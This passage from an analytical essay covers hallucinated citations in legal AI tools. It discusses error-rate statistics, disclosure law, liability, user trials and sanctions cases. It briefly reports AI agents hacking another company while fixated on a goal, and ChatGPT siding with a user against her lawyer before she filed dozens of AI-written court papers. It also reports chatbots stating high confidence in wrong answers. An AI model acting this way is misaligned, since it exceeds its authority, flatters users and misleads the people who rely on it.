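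The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true error rate at which a perfect result would not be very unlikely. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after a perfect score on *n* questions is about 3/*n*.

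| Questions tested | 95% interval if about 17% of answers are hallucinated | Upper limit if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% to 27% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 12% to 22% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 13% to 21% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 15% to 19% | 0.3% |

Breaking results down by question type makes each sample smaller. Magesh and colleagues used 22 false-premise questions. If a tool failed three of them, its failure rate would be 14%, but the confidence interval would run from about 5% to 33%, using a method suited to small samples. A developer would need about 870 questions in total to estimate a rate of 17% to within five points for each of four question types.

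Comparing products also requires large samples. A tester needs about 680 questions per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 10% and 15%. Giving both products the same questions can reduce that number, because some questions are hard for every tool.

A large number of claims can also make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a developer checks 200 answers with ten claims each and finds that 2% of the 2,000 claims are false. If the claims were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. But errors tend to cluster in particular answers. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same answer, the margin rises to about 1.2 points.

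These intervals don't account for grading mistakes. Suppose graders catch 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If they report a rate of 17%, the true rate is about 14%, since 0.90 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% is about 17%. The problem is worse at very low rates, because the same graders would report 5% for a perfect tool. So a developer that advertises a rate below 1% should also report how often its graders make mistakes.

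### Arguments over publishing error rates

The main argument for disclosure is that customers can't compare products without it. If they can't tell which tool is more accurate, vendors have less reason to spend money on accuracy than on features that show up in a demonstration.

Developers can also see patterns of failure that no single customer would recognise. Suppose a tool makes a particular mistake once in every 10,000 questions. A lawyer who asks 500 questions a year has about a 5% chance of encountering it that year, and would probably take it for a one-off. Thomson Reuters had received more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024, enough for about 150 such mistakes at that rate. But a developer learns of a mistake only if someone notices and reports it, or if its own staff check a sample of answers.

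Buyers should ask what sources a legal tool is built on, but the answer is a poor substitute for testing the tool. In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both searched large professional databases of American law, yet one hallucinated about twice as often as the other. A commentary published by Fortune (2026) takes a different view, arguing that buyers should ask what a tool is built on rather than how it performs on a benchmark.

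A more practical objection is that error rates go out of date whenever a developer changes the model, the database or the search system. A version number and date would let buyers recognise an old figure. Developers also need to test updates anyway, so they should have newer figures than anyone else. But small changes in the rate are hard to detect, since distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 questions per version. It would therefore be more sensible to require new figures after major changes than after every adjustment.

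Developers could also game a benchmark by fixing the errors it reveals without improving the tool overall. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions out of the public dataset to stop models from learning the answers there, but the vendors had already received all 202 questions during the test. A regular public test would need fresh questions each time, as a bar exam does, and should also report how often tools decline to answer.

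The objection about trust is harder to answer. Suppose a tool hallucinates in 17% of answers and wary lawyers catch 90% of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1.7% of answers. If a new version hallucinates in only 5% of answers but lawyers relax and catch only half of the errors, that share rises to 2.5%, so the better tool does more harm. This could happen even if no figure were published, since lawyers also gain confidence from marketing and from a run of good answers. A breakdown by question type is less likely to make them trust every answer, because it shows where the tool is weak.

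Companies also have reason to worry that plaintiffs will use their disclosures against them. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an example from a lawsuit already under way. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over court filings that ChatGPT wrote for a former claimant. OpenAI had publicly described how its AI agents hacked another company, calling them "hyperfocused" on a goal. Nippon cited that account to dispute OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT merely predicts words and can't intend anything.

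A company that keeps its test results private still faces legal risk. A plaintiff can usually demand relevant internal results during a lawsuit, and results that the company hid from customers would look worse than results it published. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a warning added after an injury to prove that the earlier product needed one, but the rule doesn't protect the test data.

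The most serious obstacle to disclosure is probably competition. If one company publishes a carefully measured hallucination rate of 10% and its rivals publish only slogans, customers may choose a rival whose product is worse. This risk is a good reason to require all vendors to publish the same set of figures. Large law firms, courts and law libraries could enforce that rule without legislation by refusing to buy tools from vendors that don't comply.

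### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would require several items in the disclosure table, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt.

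Research tools for lawyers generally fall outside this category because a law firm isn't a judicial authority. The same software could therefore be high-risk when sold to a court for judges' research but not when sold to lawyers. The classification depends on the developer's intended use, as described in its instructions and marketing. However, a fabricated case can also mislead a judge when it appears in a lawyer's brief.

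Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the developer measured it, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For a court research tool, those circumstances should include gaps in its database and areas of law where it is less accurate. The article doesn't specifically require developers to report how often a tool declines to answer. It also doesn't define hallucination, so a developer could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting a hallucination rate per claim, which can look much lower than the rate per answer.

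These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include a court research tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes.

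Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have had a separate duty under Article 53 to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. A legal publisher that builds a research tool on Claude or GPT for the EU market would be entitled to this information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

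This duty gives lawyers little direct help. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's size, input formats and training data, but not a hallucination rate. The publisher also doesn't have to pass the information on to its customers.

### American law on accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its best-known case about legal AI concerns DoNotPay, which advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

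DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC approved the final order in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The notice had to warn them about the limitations of the legal features, according to the FTC's case summary. The order also bars DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

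Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more of DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the company to publish clear disclaimers about possible inaccuracies and explain in detail how its AI worked. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) rejected both requests, saying that its order already dealt with the alleged deception. DoNotPay must support any claim about performance with "competent and reliable evidence" that meets the accepted standards of the relevant field.

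DoNotPay could comply with the FTC's order by testing its service or by dropping the claims. The order doesn't require it to give new customers an error rate. The order binds only DoNotPay, but other companies can learn from it what the FTC expects.

For legal publishers, the difficult cases are claims that are literally true but easy to misread. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives a reasonable member of its audience. LexisNexis could have supported the literal meaning of its promise of hallucination-free linked citations by showing that the links led to real documents. If reasonable lawyers understood the promise to cover the answers as well, LexisNexis would also have needed evidence about the answers. A phrase such as "cite with confidence" is harder to challenge, because a court might treat it as a vague boast.

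A Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI that summarises patients' records, is closer to a rule about hallucination rates. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the company advertised a rate of less than 0.001%, or less than 1 in 100,000, for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the Texas attorney general considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have violated the state's consumer protection law. Pieces denied any violation and told the HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate.

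The five-year settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised accuracy metric means or have an outside auditor substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' known limitations. Under the 3/*n* rule, supporting a severe-error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. A legal vendor that advertised a similar rate would need a test of about that size.

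The settlement covers only one company, but a similar argument could apply to legal tools sold in Texas. The state's consumer law also protects business customers with assets below $25 million, which would include most small law firms. Many other states protect only people who buy for personal or household use, so a self-represented litigant might have a claim there even if a law firm would not.

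Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on false advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited such claims to plaintiffs whose sales or business reputation suffered, and it specifically excluded businesses that a supplier had misled into buying a poor product. Magesh and colleagues write that customers can recover damages under the Act too, which seems wrong. LexisNexis could sue Thomson Reuters over a false accuracy claim that cost it sales, but a law firm that bought the product would have to rely on other laws.

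### Liability for failing to warn

Litle, Morris and Das (2026) report in *When the Tool Breaks* that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit removed a lawyer from a criminal appeal in April 2026 and denied him payment. The case appears to be *U.S. v. Farris*, which involved false quotations from CoCounsel. The lawyer had admitted that the tool also misrepresented holdings. Nobody named Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel's vendor, in any proceeding, although the defendant lost his lawyer partway through the appeal. Litle and colleagues think this division of the consequences is unfair and propose a form of product liability for legal AI vendors.

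No court appears to have ruled on whether the developer of a legal research tool is liable when the tool fabricates an authority. A client harmed by a fabricated authority would most likely sue the lawyer for malpractice. To succeed against the developer for failure to warn, the client would generally have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better warning would have prevented the harm. The developer's own tests could be strong evidence of what it knew. The client would have more trouble showing that a better warning would have prevented the harm, because a lawyer who ignored a general warning might also have ignored a specific one.

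The client might also have to convince a court that the tool's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in the book, but suggested that it might cover faulty software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned its app's design. A fabricated case raises both issues, because the false text resembles the contents of a book but may result from a design that lets a model write citations without looking them up.

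American courts also often reject product liability claims when the only loss is financial. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't compensate law firms for sanctions or lost fees either.

A claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover financial loss, but only if the plaintiff reasonably relied on the statement. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable on this basis for false information from its chatbot. Lawyers have a professional duty to check citations, whereas a passenger has no such duty to check an airline's statements about its own policies.

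Developers can also argue that a trained professional stands between the tool and the client. Under a similar principle in American drug law, a manufacturer usually has to warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. But that warning has to give the doctor enough information to judge the risk, so the analogy helps developers less than it first seems to. By analogy, "may occasionally produce inaccuracies" would be a poor warning from a developer that knew which research tasks its tool was likely to get wrong.

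A related defence is that companies needn't warn trained users about dangers they already know about. By 2026, most lawyers know that AI can invent cases. But unless the developer tells them, they have no way of knowing that a particular version often misses overruled decisions or does badly on one state's housing law. Neither defence fits self-represented litigants, who have no professional checking the work.

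Contracts limit what customers can recover. Software companies commonly sell their products without promising accuracy and cap their liability at the fees paid over a set period. Suppose a firm pays $6,000 a year, has a contract with a one-year cap, and loses $50,000 because the tool made up a case. It could recover at most $6,000 under the contract, even if it proved the vendor was at fault. Courts may refuse to enforce such limits if there was fraud, and the limits generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the firm's client.

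Nippon Life, the insurer suing OpenAI, is one of those outsiders. Kalish recounts its allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, which agreed that he had "gaslit" her. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, at least one of which contained a fabricated citation. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process and practising law without a licence.

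In May, OpenAI asked the court to end the case, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and as a word predictor that can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways, but the two descriptions are compatible because a tool can be useful without intending anything. Still, the more OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as useful for legal work, the more foreseeable it is that people will rely on its answers.

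Nippon replied that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tools, whether or not the tools have intentions. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Better disclosure of error rates might not have prevented the dispute, because the alleged harm came mainly from ChatGPT encouraging a hopeless case. *Designed to Cross* argues that the problem was ChatGPT's design, which never made it refuse to act as a lawyer, rather than its accuracy or disclaimers. A win for Nippon would not settle whether a law firm could recover from a research vendor whose tool invented a case, because the firm would have accepted the vendor's terms and had its own duty to check the tool's output.

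## Do warnings and published error rates change how lawyers work?

Looking up a case takes so little effort, and a false citation can do so much damage, that a lawyer should nearly always check, whatever error rate the developer publishes. The rate is more useful for choosing a tool and deciding which answers need the closest reading. It is harder to establish whether lawyers respond to warnings and published error rates. In experiments, warnings made other users better at spotting false answers. But courts keep sanctioning lawyers who knew that AI invents authorities and did not check their citations.

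### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that checking a citation costs *c*, that the citation has a probability *p* of being false, and that filing a false one costs the lawyer *L* on average. Checking pays when

*pL* > *c*

which means that *p* has to be greater than *c*/*L*. If a check costs $25, or five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, and a false citation costs $10,000 in fines, wasted work and lost clients, the threshold is 0.25%.

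Lawyers would have a reason to stop looking up cases only if a tool's published false-citation rate fell below 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The lowest rate in the research on free ChatGPT models was about five times that, at 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024. At 1.23%, a lawyer who skips a check saves $25 but loses $123 on average.

The threshold depends on the kind of check and how often an error has consequences. In the last column below, only one false citation in 20 leads to the $10,000 loss, so the average loss per false citation is $500.

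| Check | Assumed cost | Threshold if every error costs $10,000 | Threshold if one error in 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case | $25 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Read the cited passage | $75 | 0.75% | 15% |
| Read the whole opinion and its later history | $300 | 3% | 60% |

The last column may help explain why some lawyers don't check. A lawyer who worries only about getting caught, and thinks that seldom happens, might look up citations from GPT-5.1 (6.57% false) but not from GPT-4o. For that lawyer, a low published rate would be a reason to check less. But the calculation is a poor guide to what lawyers should do, because it leaves out their duty to the court and the harm to a client who loses a case through an error that nobody traces to AI.

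Published error rates matter more when checking takes longer. Suppose a brief cites 20 authorities. Ten are for simple statutory points, where the tool misstates its source 2% of the time, and ten are for points on which cases conflict, where it does so 15% of the time. On average, 1.7 of the 20 citations would be wrong. A lawyer with time to read only ten sources in full would find an average of 0.85 errors by choosing at random, but 1.5 by reading the ten on the conflicting points. A single average rate for the tool would not help the lawyer choose which sources to read.

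Lawyers can also use published error rates to decide which tool to buy. If one tool hallucinates in 5% of answers and another in 15%, and a lawyer catches 90% of the errors from either, uncaught errors remain in 0.5% and 1.5% of answers. A lawyer who asks 500 questions a year would miss five fewer errors with the more accurate tool. Even if each uncaught error causes an average loss of only $500, that tool is worth $2,500 more a year.

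LLRX recommends using the research to choose tools, word questions neutrally, and match the amount of checking to the risk. It suggests extra scrutiny for local law, lower courts, recently changed doctrines, and surveys of many states' laws.

### A trial with 127 law students

The decision model describes what a careful lawyer would do. The most useful study of finished work is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. It compared students who used vLex's Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model) or no AI. Both tools were 2024 versions.

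Each of the 127 students completed six tasks, two under each condition, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine. The tasks, which the researchers developed with practising lawyers, included writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so stronger students were unlikely to all end up with the same one.

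The results below come from a March 2025 draft, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes the draft's hallucination counts.

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, four of six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | baseline |
| Time saved, five of six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | baseline |
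| Gain in productivity | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% | baseline |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

A 37% time saving alone would raise output per hour by about 59%, so the productivity figures apparently also account for quality. The published version gives a narrower range of 50% to 130% for the statistically significant gains. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes an earlier trial with GPT-4 in which students also worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

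Most of the improvement in the newer trial was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. o1-preview made students more accurate only on the task that limited them to a single document, a complaint. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement. This calls for caution because a supervising lawyer may read a polished memo less suspiciously than a clumsy one with just as many errors.

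The hallucination counts are too small to support strong conclusions. If every student finished every task, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so even o1-preview led to only about one hallucination per 23 pieces. vLex advertised that Vincent produced "even fewer than humans", but the difference was one hallucination. The gap between o1-preview, with 11, and Vincent, with 3, is more meaningful. If the two tools were equally likely to cause a hallucination, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. This suggests that retrieval helped, though the published abstract claims only that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

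These counts also depend on both how often the tools made errors and how often the students caught them. They leave out any invented case that a student deleted before handing in the memo. The trial compared tools, so it can't show what effect a warning or a published error rate would have had.

It does suggest that lawyers have time to check. If they saved time at the same rate as the students who used Vincent, a four-hour task would take 34 to 89 minutes less. That is enough for roughly seven to eighteen five-minute lookups, on top of any checking the students already did.

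A second Minnesota trial examined the timing of AI use within a task. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz released it in April 2026. About 100 students summarised a legal rule from five sources, answered questions on it, wrote a memo applying it to new facts, and then revised the memo. Only one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the summary, but both used it for the revision, which had a 20-minute limit.

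The students who used AI for the summary wrote better summaries and finished sooner. They also did better on the later memo, which both groups had to write without AI. But the hurried revision at the end often made the work slightly worse, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are rushed or tired. Both groups used AI for that revision, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the deadline. AI also tended to worsen the best students' work and improve the weakest students' work in the trial.

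### Warnings, stated confidence and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students in a simulated flight task. Students with a usually reliable automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments in front of them were accurate. A lawyer who trusts an AI summary with a link to the opinion is in a similar position, because the opinion that contradicts a false summary is one click away.

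A general warning can help people spot false answers, at least the first time they see it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 online participants answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. Some participants also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning improved their detection of false answers without significantly reducing their trust in genuine ones. The participants were members of the public rating short answers, not lawyers who had seen the same tool's warning hundreds of times.

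Uncertainty expressed in the answer itself can also change behaviour, depending on the wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

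A tool's expressions of doubt help lawyers only if they apply to the answers most likely to be wrong. LLRX reports that the 2023 models in *Large Legal Fictions* showed no correlation between expressed confidence and accuracy. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, found a similar problem in early 2026. They gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence in every answer from 1 to 10.

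| Chatbot | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers, out of 60 | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

A lawyer who checked only the answers rated below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors and none of Meta AI's nineteen. Perplexity, which searches the web, invented a seven-day period for a seller to fix a breach; the statute requires 30 days' notice. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have inflated the ratings, because it told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. Ordinary users might see more hedging.

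Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which may discourage companies from using them in legal research tools, since lawyers could cancel their subscriptions.

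A legal tool could also mark which sentences need checking. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony that witnesses give before trial. A language model extracts facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. A model then compares the summary with that list, shows which facts are missing or only partly covered, and checks whether each citation supports its sentence.

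In one example, a summary described a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony confirmed the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The user can click through to the passage and decide whether to change the text. The prototype can also compare two summaries side by side, highlighting the facts they share and those that appear in only one summary.

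Farzi and colleagues worked with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, so a tool that directs a lawyer to the right line could save a lot of reading. They demonstrated a prototype but did not test whether lawyers who use it catch more errors. The prototype uses a language model to judge the summary, so it can miss errors or flag correct sentences.

In a 2021 study, highlighting the source text behind a summary reportedly increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts caught more mistakes, because they would also have finished sooner if the highlights had made them trust false sentences as well as true ones.

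### Lawyers who knew the risk

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. While 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases can be punished as contempt of court, 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-checked AI output. Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

Experience of errors may teach people to check, but frequent checking could also explain the link, because a student who checks every citation will discover more fakes than one who seldom checks. The survey used a convenience sample and relied on students' own accounts of their habits, so it can't show which explanation is right.

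A Delaware case shows that general knowledge of AI tools may not prevent errors in a lawyer's own work. In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, signed a brief that contained invented quotations and false descriptions of real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he had drafted parts of it with Perplexity Enterprise, which he was testing for the firm. Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself.

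According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the other side pointed out the errors on 27 January, and Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the claim that company fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake in the business, a claim that appears nowhere in that decision. Rollo then insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments, and complained that his opponents had gone to the court without talking to him first.

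In July, Will ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. On 13 November 2026 she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. The firm escaped a penalty because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees before the filing, Brinsa reports. She did not order Rollo to take a course on AI, because he had already completed several and led training at the firm.

Rollo had little need for a developer's warning that AI can produce false authorities. The errors reached the court because he relied on other people to find them. A published hallucination rate for Perplexity probably would not have changed that, though a flag beside the *Perconti* sentence might have prompted someone to look up the case. Even a specific warning has limits. After his opponents pointed out problems in the brief, Rollo's first correction still contained the false statements.

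Reliance on colleagues also played a part in a Kansas patent case. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had signed filings containing fabricated and misrepresented authority. The local counsel, one of the five, admitted that he should have checked the citations, according to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly. The most junior lawyer's supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check them. If five people each independently checked half of what they signed, all five would skip the same document only about 3% of the time, but extra signatures help much less if each signer assumes that someone else has done the checking.

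Lack of time is another common explanation. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge sanctioned two other lawyers but not him. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to "catch up" on a filing in 2026 and later resigned.

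The decision model's figure of $25 per check doesn't always hold near a deadline. A lawyer with 30 citations and an hour left has time for about 12 five-minute checks, and doing more risks missing the deadline. A general error rate doesn't help that lawyer choose which 12 to check, but a reliable flag on individual citations would.

Even a personal penalty doesn't always change how a lawyer works. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a New Jersey lawyer $5,000 for filing invented citations a second time. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the lawyer could not give "any valid reason" for failing to check them. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that two months earlier, a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's repeated false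 citations.

These cases show that some informed lawyers still don't check their citations, but not how many. Lawyers who read a warning, looked up their citations and removed a fake one never appear in a sanctions order, so court records can't show how many errors warnings prevent.

### Can disclosure do harm?

The most likely problem with a permanent warning is that people stop noticing it. A lawyer who opens a research tool twice each working day would see the same sentence about 500 times a year. For comparison, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Some overrides were sensible, because many alerts did not matter for the patient.

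Warnings on individual citations would be less repetitive, but lawyers could still get into the habit of ignoring them if most were wrong. By the earlier estimate, only about 11% of the flags from a GPT-5 citation checker would be right in a brief with five false citations out of 100. A lawyer might stop checking the flags after finding that the first eight were wrong.

A low published rate could also reassure lawyers too much. People find rare errors harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Yet the total number of misses fell from about 35 per 1,000 images to 3, because there were far fewer tools to miss. Checking a legal citation is a different task, but the same trade-off applies.

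A better tool can still do more harm if lawyers check it less, as in the earlier example. This risk is higher for a small improvement that is heavily advertised than for a large one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, a lawyer who used to catch 90% of the errors loses the benefit if they now catch only 87.5%. If it falls to 1%, the lawyer could stop checking completely and do no worse than before, though a $25 check would still be worth making.

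A high published error rate could instead lead lawyers to avoid a useful tool. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced lawyers at a New Jersey public defenders' office put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which answered using a small set of relevant briefs. The lawyers found problems in 66% of the answers, a rate the paper calls unacceptable for this work. It also cites interviews from 2025 in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

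Caution makes sense when a client's liberty is at stake. But the 66% includes wordy and incomplete answers as well as false citations, and a defender can handle a wordy answer much more easily than an invented case. If the smallest time savings in the student trial carried over to a 40-hour week of legal writing, a lawyer who avoided AI would lose about five hours a week. To decide whether caution justifies that loss, an office needs to know how many of the 66 answers would have misled a lawyer.

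## What must lawyers do once they know a tool can fabricate?

Lawyers have to check every authority they put before a court, whichever tool supplied it. American and English judges agree on that, and by 2026 they no longer accepted ignorance of AI's faults as an excuse. They agree less on how severely to punish a lawyer who didn't check. It is also less clear how much checking a lawyer owes a client on work no judge will see.

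### How many cases have come to light

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate UK list reached 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed cases in October, the barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee had known of only two or three British cases in February 2025.

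Self-represented litigants account for most entries in both lists. The American figures below come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It counted the rows in Charlotin's database on 12 October.

| | United States, Charlotin's database | United Kingdom, Lee's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,492 | 100 |
| Self-represented litigants | 59% | 64% |
| Lawyers | 39% | 18% |
| Other, mixed or unclear | about 1% | 18% |

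Courts seldom find out which tool caused the error. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 include the tool's name. ChatGPT or a GPT model appears in about 57 of those, Claude in 14, Copilot in 6, Gemini in 5 and Perplexity in 3. Between 30 and 40 list a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. These numbers can't show which tools are safest, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each.

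The totals aren't error rates either. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. Suppose people file 20,000 documents with false citations in a year. If someone notices the error in 20% of them, judges discuss half of those, and Charlotin and his contributors find 80% of the decisions, the database gains 1,600 entries. If opponents then start using citation checkers and the share noticed rises to 40%, the database gains 3,200 entries, even though the number of documents with false citations is the same.

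The recent decline in cases also needs care, because the later counts will probably rise. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better AI tools, which is plausible. But the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the fourth quarter's total, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The type of error may also be changing. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit that the problem now often appears as false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

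A more direct approach is to search the filings themselves, as Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) did in *A Typology of Typos*. They searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid citations. The first explanation they consider is that humans are bad at citation too. Suppose typing mistakes made 3% of citations invalid before ChatGPT existed, and AI now supplies 1% of all citations and gets 7% of those wrong. The overall rate would rise from 3% to 3.04%, which would be very hard to detect. Their result therefore fits Charlotin's own view that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", but it can't rule out thousands of fabricated authorities.

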